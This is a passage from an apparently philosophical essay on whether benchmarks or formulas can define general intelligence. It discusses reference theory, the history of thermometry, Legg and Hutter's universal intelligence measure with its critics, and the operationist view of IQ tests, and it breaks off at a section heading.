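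Putnam applies the idea to operational definitions. A practical test for water, he says, is "simply a way of pointing out a standard". The standard is the stuff that normally passes the test, and any other sample is water if it is the same liquid as that stuff. A sample can therefore pass the test without being water. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that a modern chemist could tell from gold but Archimedes could not. If "gold" had meant whatever passed the tests of the day, Archimedes would have been right to call the metal gold, and the word would have changed its meaning whenever the tests improved. Putnam thinks it more plausible that Archimedes would have been wrong. By the same reasoning, a better benchmark need not change the meaning of "general intelligence".

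This also partly answers Strawson's complaint that scientific replacements for everyday concepts change the subject. According to *Naming and Necessity*, a biologist who denies that whales are fish is correcting other people's beliefs about fish, not introducing a new concept. People who named kinds of animals before anyone had studied their anatomy allowed for such corrections.

But reference-fixing can fail. If a few of the original samples of gold turn out to be pyrites, we throw them out. If the samples turn out to be a thorough mixture, we may have to say that there are two kinds of gold, or give up the word. Anyone who uses a benchmark to point to general intelligence assumes that most high scorers share a single ability. But people and machines might reach the same score in ways that have nothing important in common, in which case the benchmark would not pick out a single property.

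### Boyd and Moral Twin Earth

In 1988 Richard Boyd extended this account of reference to moral words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) calls such philosophers "synthetic naturalists". They hold that moral properties are natural properties but deny that any definition in scientific terms gives the meaning of "good". Some of them, including Nicholas Sturgeon, can answer "goodness" when asked which natural property goodness is, without offering another name for it.

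Boyd held that a word refers, roughly, to the property that causally regulates its use in a way that tends to make people's beliefs about the property more accurate over time. He suggested that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, and that tend to support one another. A competent speaker could doubt this, just as Oscar could have doubted that water was H2O.

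Horgan and Timmons accept for the sake of argument that some natural property regulates our use of "right" in Boyd's way, and they suppose that this property is described by a theory that judges acts by their consequences. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "right" to assess acts and decide what to do, and they treat what is right as especially important. But the property that regulates their use of the word is described by a theory of duties that hold whatever the consequences. The difference might arise because they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

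Suppose a visitor from Earth says it was right to break a promise in order to help a stranger, and her host says it was not. On Boyd's account, their words refer to different properties, so both may be speaking the truth. Oscar and his double would be in the same position if they argued over whether XYZ is "water", and they could drop the argument once they had learned some chemistry. But the visitor and her host seem to have a real disagreement that would remain even if they learned everything they could about what regulates their words. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" does not get its reference the way "water" does.

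Naturalists have several answers. One is that the visitor and her host can disagree about what to do even if their words refer to different properties. This preserves the disagreement but explains it as a clash of attitudes, much as Ayer and Stevenson would have. Another is that the story leaves out the most important regulating cause. Both peoples need some way of living together, and if that need ultimately shapes how both use "right", then the word refers to the same property on both planets and one people has made mistakes about it. A naturalist who says this has to describe the shared property in enough detail for us to check.

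Non-naturalists are not clearly better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Matti Eklund's argument that two communities might use words with the same practical role for two different *non-natural* properties, unless that role is enough to determine what the words refer to. Moral Twin Earth is therefore a problem for any theory on which something other than practical role can settle what "right" refers to. It counts against a simple causal theory of moral words, but goodness could still be a natural property, because "good" might refer to one in some other way.

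"Intelligent" may not work like "water" either. A liquid is water because of its composition, but few people think that an intelligent thing has to be made of any particular material. Temperature is a closer comparison, since a gas and a block of iron can have the same temperature despite their different structures. People also measured temperature long before they knew what it was.

### Judging thermometers without knowing the temperature

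The philosopher Hasok Chang wrote a history of temperature measurement, and the course slides in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce many of his figures. Suppose we fill one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, mark each 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26.

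To find out which is right, we would have to know how the volume of each liquid depends on temperature. But we could discover this only by measuring temperatures, and for that we already need a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. A strict operationalist avoids it by saying there are three kinds of temperature, and a conventionalist avoids it by choosing one thermometer as the standard, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist, who thinks at most one of the three is correct, has to find another way.

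Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, where water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should be at 40. At that point a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc concluded in 1772 that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each degree, and nobody could check this without a trustworthy thermometer. In the early 1800s John Dalton and René-Just Haüy both rejected his result, using rival versions of the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Dalton argued that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, and Haüy argued that they were lower.

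Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to argue for air thermometers in 1821. He took the pressure of a gas to be *P* = *K*₁ρ²*c*² and its temperature to be *T* = *K*₂ρ*c*², where ρ is the density of the gas, *c* is the amount of free caloric in each molecule, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are constants. Dividing one equation by the other gives *P* = (*K*₁/*K*₂)ρ*T*. So at constant pressure, the volume of the gas is proportional to its temperature, and an air thermometer is accurate. This conclusion is close to what physicists believe today, although caloric does not exist.

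Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He checked only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other, which he called "comparability". Mercury thermometers did not agree, because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of Choisy-le-Roi crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Regnault then filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and up to about 340°C their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

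The test requires only that a real property has one value in a given situation. If two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong, whatever heat is. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to find the temperature of a little air in its narrow tubes. Chang defends this because any error there would have been small, and because the test was whether the final readings agreed, however Regnault had reached them.

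Agreement of this kind can rule out a bad instrument, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones are accurate. If every mercury thermometer had come from the same glassworks, they might all have agreed at 350°C and still been wrong. As NYU's notes on a later chapter point out, Regnault did not show that air expands evenly with temperature. He also found that a different gas gave readings almost 3 degrees below those of air at about 320°C. If thermometers filled with the same gas had always agreed perfectly, whichever gas it was, he could not have used comparability to choose between the gases.

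### Kelvin's scale and kinetic energy

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. In 1854 he defined temperature using an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work without waste and gives out the rest to a cold one. The ratio of the two temperatures is the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

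*T*(hot) / *T*(cold) = *Q*(in) / *Q*(out)

Such an engine, whatever it contained, would give out about 73.2% of the heat it took in when running between boiling water and melting ice. If the two temperatures are 100 degrees apart, then *T*(cold) = 0.732 × (*T*(cold) + 100), which puts melting ice at about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, but Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show his absolute temperature exactly. No real gas is ideal, so he and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the slight change in temperature on the other side. An ideal gas would not have changed temperature, so they could use the size of the change to estimate how far to correct a real gas thermometer.

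They had to measure that change with ordinary thermometers, so the reasoning was partly circular. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Chang does not think Regnault escaped circularity either. He describes scientists repeatedly using an imperfect instrument to develop a theory, then using the theory to improve the instrument. The circularity is harmless if the corrections get smaller and the results fit together better each time, but that might not have happened.

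Philosophers often say that physicists discovered that temperature is mean kinetic energy, the average energy of the molecules' motion. For an ideal gas, the mean kinetic energy of molecules moving from place to place is (3/2)*kT*, where *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature. But in *Naming and Necessity* Kripke preferred to speak of heat, partly because physicists might have defined the temperature scale by kinetic energy, in which case they did not discover the identity. He also set aside the question of how temperature in thermodynamics relates to temperature in statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of large numbers of particles.

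The claim that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy is false as a general identity. The electrons that carry current in a piece of copper at room temperature have about a hundred times the mean kinetic energy that the ideal-gas formula predicts, because quantum mechanics prevents them from all settling into the lowest energy states. Radiation in an empty oven has a temperature although it contains no molecules. These are actual cases, so they refute the identity without relying on intuitions about what is possible. Physicists now use a more general definition, based on how the number of microscopic arrangements open to a system grows as it gains energy, and they can derive the ideal-gas formula from it. Similarly, a score might track intelligence well in the people for whom psychologists designed the test and badly in machines.

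### Three conditions for a score

A score could help to identify general intelligence in the way that thermometers helped to identify temperature, if it met three conditions.

Independent measures should agree with the benchmark. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and his critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU, Chang thinks each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. This agreement was some evidence for them because the methods had different sources of error. Two benchmarks with similar questions, or with answers in the same training data, may share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Psychologists look for agreement between independent measures, among other things, when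 they examine the construct validity of an intelligence test.

We should also have a theory of what the measures track. It should explain why a system with more of the property scores higher, and predict the results of tests nobody has run yet. The theory needs support from outside the scores, because a theory can favour the right measure by chance, as Laplace's did with thermometers.

Finally, the theory should explain the errors in the first measure. When physicists replaced mercury thermometers with better ones, they could also explain what was wrong with the old ones. The glass expanded as well as the mercury, and different glasses expanded by different amounts. Someone who says that a system's benchmark score is too high should likewise be able to say what raised it, roughly by how much, and for which other systems it would do the same. Otherwise they may just be refusing to accept an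 unwelcome result. But if a score can have such errors, it is not itself general intelligence, because a system can score higher than its intelligence warrants.

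## Universal intelligence: defining the concept by a formula

General intelligence doesn't seem to be simple in the way that Moore thought yellow and good were. If it were, nobody could write an equation for it. We could explain intelligence to someone who had never met the word by talking about learning from experience, solving unfamiliar problems and choosing sensible means to one's ends. She could then probably pick out intelligent people and animals herself.

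Psychologists have explained intelligence this way for over a century. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter quote W. F. Dearborn, who called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and David Wechsler, who mentioned acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. J. Drever called intelligence "indefinable" but then gave the two definitions he found least unsatisfactory. He may have meant only that it is hard to define well, as many complex notions are.

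Psychologists also disagree about whether intelligence is one ability or several, but that dispute is about how minds work. Even if a single ability lay behind everything people do well, we would explain it by what it enables them to do, so the concept of intelligence would still be complex.

Many of the definitions of intelligence fail, but in a different way from definitions of "good". V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence in 1921 as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. It obviously isn't, and we can say what it lacks, which is the ability to use the knowledge in its books. Moore thought that adding a missing part could never repair a failed definition of "good".

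If intelligence is complex, an open question counts only against the definition we are testing. A correct definition should eventually seem to state what we meant, as Ross said of correct analyses. That may take a long time if the definition has to systematise many platitudes that speakers follow but cannot state, as Jackson thinks is the case for "right".

### Describing and praising at once

The question might also stay open for another reason. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. For example, calling somebody "open-minded" describes how they respond to evidence and also praises them for it. "Health" is thick too. The World Health Organization defines it as "complete physical, mental, and social well-being", which is partly a description of an organism and partly a view about which conditions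 are desirable.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that AGI is a thick concept too. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels of AGI, whereas a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, choosing between these means deciding which tasks are valuable.

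This argument contains two claims, which affect the openness test differently. One is that calling something intelligent praises it. If so, someone can accept every fact about a system's score and still withhold the praise, so the question stays open for the reason Ayer and Stevenson gave. Its openness would then be no evidence that the definition had got the descriptive part of the word's meaning wrong.

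The claim about praise is harder to defend for "intelligent" than for "good". A detective can call a murderer highly intelligent and wish he were not. She may still be crediting him with a kind of excellence, but people also admire speed, and few would conclude from this that "fast" is evaluative.

The other claim is that values determine which abilities count as intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that definitions vary between cultures and that experts do not agree on one. Experts might disagree for other reasons, such as the word's vagueness. But anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much chess, conversation and making coffee each count towards it, and facts about how well a machine does them do not determine the weights. On this weaker claim, the question can close only for people who have agreed on the weights.

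Even if intelligence is thick in both ways, the counterexample test still works on its descriptive part. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and easy to measure, but people would reject it whatever they valued, because fast runners are not always clever.

### What ten definitions have in common

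Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. They had already published a survey of "70-odd" definitions, *A collection of definitions of intelligence*. For *Universal Intelligence* they picked ten by psychologists and looked for what these had in common. In all ten, an individual interacts with an environment. The individual can succeed or fail, which implies some goal. And the definitions emphasise learning and adapting, which implies that the individual does not know the environment fully in advance. They put these features together as follows:

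> Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Legg and Hutter chose those ten because they thought they all took a similar view, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A statement signed by 52 experts defined intelligence differently, as a general capability that includes reasoning, planning, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter answer that their definition covers these capacities implicitly, because people need them to achieve goals. They define intelligence by its effects and leave open what produces them, which allows for machines with capacities that people lack.

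Herbert Woodrow's definition, "the capacity to acquire capacity", is a harder case. It is unclear whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but the adult can do more. Chen recalls that Carnap found a similar ambiguity in "probability", which some people used for how strongly evidence supports a claim and others for how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought no broader concept covered both, so anyone proposing a definition first had to say which one they were defining.

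Legg and Hutter say intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. But their measure counts success, and an agent can succeed because it learned quickly or because its designers built the right knowledge into it. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance because training data can give a system skill without any general ability to reason.

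### From the definition to the formula

In Legg and Hutter's formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count can learn to guess better. Legg and Hutter can use rewards to give a goal to an agent that understands no language, much as a trainer does with a dog.

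Legg and Hutter also have to decide how to count rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds an action that pays 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by about 900 to 936. To avoid choosing a cut-off, they admit only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An environment might pay at most 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The relative weight of early and late success then depends on the environment.

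Finally, Legg and Hutter need to combine the results from infinitely many environments, which they cannot weight equally. They use Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. Yet the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. The test's designers count 10 as correct because "add two" is simpler. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward this preference on average, so they give more weight to simpler environments.

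They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, but most irregular strings of that length have no short program. Which program is shortest depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore choose a "reference machine", a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. The result is this formula:

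Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- π is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
- μ is an environment, described by how likely it is to send each observation and reward after any given history. A computer must be able to calculate these probabilities.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length of its shortest description on the reference machine.
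- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that meets these conditions.
- Υ(π) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

### A benchmark that nobody can run

The formula amounts to an ideal benchmark with infinitely many tasks. Each environment is a task, *V* is the agent's score on it, and the total is the weighted sum of these scores. The formula supplies the schema's benchmark *B* but not its threshold *t*, because Legg and Hutter define only degrees of intelligence.

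Legg and Hutter check how their formula ranks several agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight because its description is fairly long. A very basic learner scores higher than Deep Blue. It keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, usually picks the best one, and tries a random action 10% of the time. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with past observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

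Nobody can build AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score, because no program can work out *K* for every input. Legg and Hutter defend using a definition that can't be computed by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, though they can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should define a concept in the strongest and cleanest way and accept that our tests for it will be imperfect. This is also a good argument for treating a score on any finite benchmark as evidence of intelligence rather than as its definition.

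A practical test would have to sample environments and replace *K* with something a computer can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo had already done something like this with the C-Test, which uses a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time. In one question, which has a complexity of 9, test-takers must say what follows a, d, g, j. But they only predict sequences and never act on an environment. Legg and Veness later worked on a test of the full measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that building one was not straightforward.

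### An example with two environments

Suppose there are only two environments. On the reference machine, the shortest description of the first is 3 bits long and that of the second is 5 bits long. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and agent B earns 0 and 1. A's score is then 2⁻³ × 1 + 2⁻⁵ × 0 = 0.125. B's is 2⁻³ × 0 + 2⁻⁵ × 1, or about 0.031, so by this definition A is four times as intelligent as B.

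Now suppose that on another machine the two lengths are the other way round:

| Reference machine | *K* of first environment | *K* of second environment | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Other | 5 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

Neither agent has changed, but B is now four times as intelligent as A. This could happen if, for example, the programming language had a built-in command for playing chess. A programmer could then describe chess in a few bits, so a chess specialist would score well.

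Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any universal machine can simulate any other if given a suitable translation program, so changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of that program. They expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple. But a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

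### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of machine can matter. They use a slightly different version of the measure, which admits a larger class of environments and gives less weight to later rewards. They call a set of weights universal if every environment in the class has a weight above zero and the weights add up to no more than 1. Averaging the environments with such weights gives a "universal mixture", and a reference machine is one way of fixing the weights. Their result about computable agents is this:

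> For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which π scores within ε of the highest score any policy can reach.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and ε can be as small as we like. Doing nothing is one such policy, so someone could choose weights under which an agent that does nothing is almost as intelligent as any agent can be. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every universal mixture and every ε > 0, there is a second mixture such that an AIXI built with the second scores within ε of the lowest possible score under the first.

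Their proof uses what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the reward is 0 for ever after. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
3. Give this environment a weight of 1/2, and multiply the ordinary weights by ε/2. Every environment still has some weight, so the result is a universal mixture.
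4. Consider an agent that has followed π so far and can expect more than ε by continuing. If it departs from π, it can expect less than ε, because it will almost certainly go to hell. So it should stick to π.
5. Following π never gives the agent any evidence against hell, since both parts of the mixture predict the same observations until it disobeys.

If ε is small enough, this argument covers as many early steps as we like, and later rewards barely affect the score. The best possible agent therefore behaves almost exactly like π, and π scores almost as well.

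Leike and Hutter also give a simpler case, an environment in which the first action leads to a reward of either 1 for ever or 0 for ever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", which is fair if any universal weights are acceptable. But they proved only that bad choices of weights exist, not that two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems differently. Legg and Hutter had found that natural choices made little difference to the ranking of their simple agents.

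### Looking for a better machine

One could reply that nobody should use a machine designed to send disobedient agents to hell, and Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural. But to exclude them in a principled way, we need to know what makes a machine natural.

Markus Müller tried to settle this by looking at how easily machines simulate one another. He hoped to find a stable distribution that would favour some machines over others, but none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and that it can simulate, with short translation programs, but someone must first choose the standard machine. This test may also admit some machines with dogmatic priors. On such a machine, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 10 extra bits if ε is 0.001. The translation in the other direction gets longer as π gets more complicated,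 so it may also be short if π is a very simple policy.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) compares the problem to asking which properties are desirable in a programming language, and suggests symmetry between reward and punishment as a candidate. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) explains the appeal. If one agent behaves as another would with all its rewards reversed, their scores should be equal and opposite. This requirement seems sensible, but it leaves a great deal of choice. For example, a machine could give equal weight to chess and chess with reversed rewards, but far more weight to both than to anything else.

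*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* also replies, more boldly, that dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature". There may be many kinds of intelligence, and we could measure chess intelligence, for example, with a machine on which chess is easy to program. This reply makes the formula more flexible but gives up on defining *general* intelligence. As with Bridgman's two kinds of length, we get a separate concept for every machine and still have to decide which of them deserves the name "general".

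Choosing a machine would not satisfy everyone. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for depending almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter could correctly answer that most environments must count for very little, because infinitely many of them share a finite total weight. But this doesn't explain why the simple ones should count for more.

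### The question stays open

For the informal definition, Moore's question becomes "This system can achieve all sorts of goals in all sorts of unfamiliar environments, but is it intelligent?" That sounds almost like a closed question. Someone who asked it would probably have a special reason, such as a suspicion about how the system achieved those goals.

The question about the formula is much more open. Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI has unlimited resources, so he can ask whether it is intelligent, and answer no, without misunderstanding either expression. Legg and Hutter reply that we do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent. This is a reasonable argument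 for their view, but they would not need one if the meaning of "intelligence" settled the matter.

As an analysis, the formula has a more serious difficulty than openness. The ordinary use of "intelligent" does not determine which reference machine to choose, and the two agents in the example show that the choice can reverse a ranking. A defender might say that the word is vague, and that one agent is definitely more intelligent than another only if it scores higher on every acceptable machine. But if all machines are acceptable, hardly any agent is definitely more intelligent than another. Whenever two computable agents would respond differently to the same history, we can choose a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that rewards one response and punishes the other. The defender needs to exclude such machines, but the meaning of "intelligent" provides no way to do so.

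### Counterexamples in both directions

An agent can also score highly without seeming intelligent. Leike and Hutter prove that some computable agent comes as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps in a table and then repeating a single action. Later rewards count for so little that the agent loses almost nothing. Legg and Hutter had already considered machines that only look up answers, and said that they "simply do not care" how an agent succeeds. That makes sense for engineers who want machines that work, but for someone who wants to know what "intelligent" means, it just rejects the counterexample.

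Intelligence without a high score is easier to find among actual people. The formula counts the rewards that an agent would earn, so it applies to people who have never taken a test, but it doesn't count what they could earn if they tried. A brilliant mathematician who found the rewards boring and pressed buttons at random would score no better than the random agent. Legg and Hutter admit that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. But the mathematician's intelligence would be observable in her published work.

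They also wonder whether people have much universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, since the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. They say this is hard to know without experiments.

If these counterexamples work, they refute the formula both as an analysis and as a discovery about what general intelligence is. Even without them, the claim of discovery would be hard to support. Chemists could examine samples of water, but nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or an AI system, so we cannot check whether the scores even rise and fall with what we call intelligence.

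### Better as an explication

Chen recommends judging definitions of intelligence as explications. The formula does better by this standard, though its results on Carnap's four requirements are uneven.

The formula is simple enough to fit on one line, but it is exact only after someone has chosen the reference machine. Legg and Hutter say that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria", but they concede in the same list of properties that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine.

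The formula has been useful for theoretical work, since researchers have proved theorems about it, including the ones that count against it. Legg and Hutter hoped that a precise definition would attract equally precise criticism, and Hutter later helped provide some. By contrast, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of the measure.

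The formula has been less useful in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. But it describes superintelligence informally, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This is a sensible way to use an ideal that nobody can measure, but it still leaves the threshold *t* undefined.

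Similarity to the ordinary concept is harder to judge. The formula ranks simple agents plausibly, and many people would accept that Deep Blue had little general intelligence. But Carnap wanted the new concept to be usable in most cases where people used the old one, and most of those cases concern humans. If humans scored below some fairly simple algorithm, few people would conclude that the algorithm was more intelligent.

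So the formula works better as an explication than as an analysis, at least for theorists who want to study an ideal agent. They adopt a family of measures, one for each reference machine, and choosing a machine means choosing how much each task counts. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li would expect values to enter through this choice. Legg and Hutter hoped to keep values out by basing the weights on computation, which belongs to no particular culture or species, but the theory of computation does not single out one machine. Anyone who uses the formula to compare two systems therefore has to name a machine and explain why tasks with short descriptions on it should count for more.

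## Intelligence quotients: "intelligence is what the tests test"

Legg and Hutter had a precise definition of intelligence but no test that could apply it exactly. American psychologists in the early 1920s had already tested army recruits on a huge scale during the First World War, but they did not agree on what intelligence was. As Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recount, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first IQ test in 1905 to identify schoolchildren with learning difficulties. Psychologists later expressed a child's result as an intelligence quotient (IQ), calculated by dividing the child's "mental age" by their actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120.

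The journalist Walter Lippmann, in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), complained that such numbers made an intelligence test look like a ruler. People have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, but Lippmann thought an intelligence test was a quite different sort of measure. The following year the psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, made a much more modest claim for the tests: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

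### What Boring claimed

Boring admitted that this definition was narrow. The ordinary word means much more, and he wished psychologists had chosen a more technical one. He offered the definition as a starting point, to use "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition", so it was a temporary stipulation. Someone could ask whether a high scorer was intelligent in the ordinary sense without contradicting him.

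Boring began to extend the definition in the same article. An intelligence test was a battery of smaller tests, such as arithmetic or verbal relations. The smaller tests correlated with one another, but usually less closely than one whole battery did with another. Boring explained this by supposing that each small test draws on both a special ability and intelligence, which is common to them all. When psychologists add up the results, the special abilities should roughly cancel out. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and a special ability to a machine that uses the power. In this analogy, people who work slowly but accurately have less power, like a car that has to climb a hill in low gear.

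Boring concluded that no test measures pure intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with his slogan. If intelligence is whatever a test tests, an arithmetic test measures it perfectly, and no special ability is left over to cancel out. He must have meant something like "what the tests have in common", which is already a theory about why people get the scores they do.

Boring also had to explain why some competent army surgeons had scored low. He said they had the knowledge and skill they needed but had probably acquired it relatively late. This is consistent as long as readers remember that he is using "intelligence" in a special sense, but one of his sub-headings, "Intelligence is Largely Predetermined at Five", makes that easy to forget. His evidence for it was that children's IQs usually change little after that age, but few readers would have taken the heading to be only about scores.

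### Bridgman's doctrine and its consequences

Four years later, Percy Bridgman turned this way of defining things into a general doctrine in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (Bridgman, 1927). He began with the shock of Einstein's theory of relativity. Physicists had assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how an observer could find out, and showed that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists could have been ready for this if they had defined their concepts by operations. Newton had written of an absolute time that flows evenly whatever else happens. Bridgman called the phrase "absolute time" meaningless because no operation measures it, which is a stronger claim than saying that absolute time does not exist.

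Boring liked the doctrine and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to have coined the name "operationism". His student S. S. Stevens promoted it aggressively in psychology. Bridgman was less pleased, and said at a 1953 symposium, "I feel that I have created a Frankenstein". Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Cumulative Record* that nobody could take Bridgman's talk of synonymy literally. If psychologists do take it literally, several things follow for IQ.

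Every new test defines a new concept, just as Bridgman's two ways of measuring length defined two concepts. The two kinds of length could share a name because their measurements agreed, but different intelligence tests agree less closely. Boring himself reported that the differences between people on one test are only "approximately, although not exactly, the same" on another. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's view would endlessly multiply concepts of length or temperature, and science would lose the simple, unified account that scientists seek. Under the same view, each revision of an IQ test's questions would create a new concept of intelligence.

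The concept also doesn't apply where nobody can carry out the procedure. Bridgman accepted this for physics, and held that statements about regions that experiments cannot reach are, strictly speaking, only loose extrapolations. By the same reasoning, nobody could say that Aristotle was intelligent, because the test didn't exist in his lifetime.

The definition also implies that no test can be wrong. Suppose a printer swaps two answers in the official scoring key. Psychologists would say that the key now marks some correct answers as mistakes. But if the key is part of the procedure, and the procedure defines the concept, the misprinted test is a perfect measure of a slightly different intelligence. A clerk could still score a test incorrectly by misreading the key.

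So "Does this test measure intelligence?" becomes a closed question, because it only asks whether the test measures what it measures.

Psychologists have never treated intelligence as simply whatever a test measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that people first valued Binet's test because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements. If they had not agreed, psychologists would have discarded the test, as they had discarded reaction time and other earlier measures. Under the strict definition, they had no reason to discard any of these, because each test perfectly measured the intelligence it defined.

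The slogan also leaves open which tests are intelligence tests. A spelling test is not one, but anyone who excludes it must already have some idea of what intelligence is. An operationist could avoid this circularity by listing the approved tests by name, but then could not explain why the list includes those tests and not the spelling test.

### Did intelligence rise with the scores?

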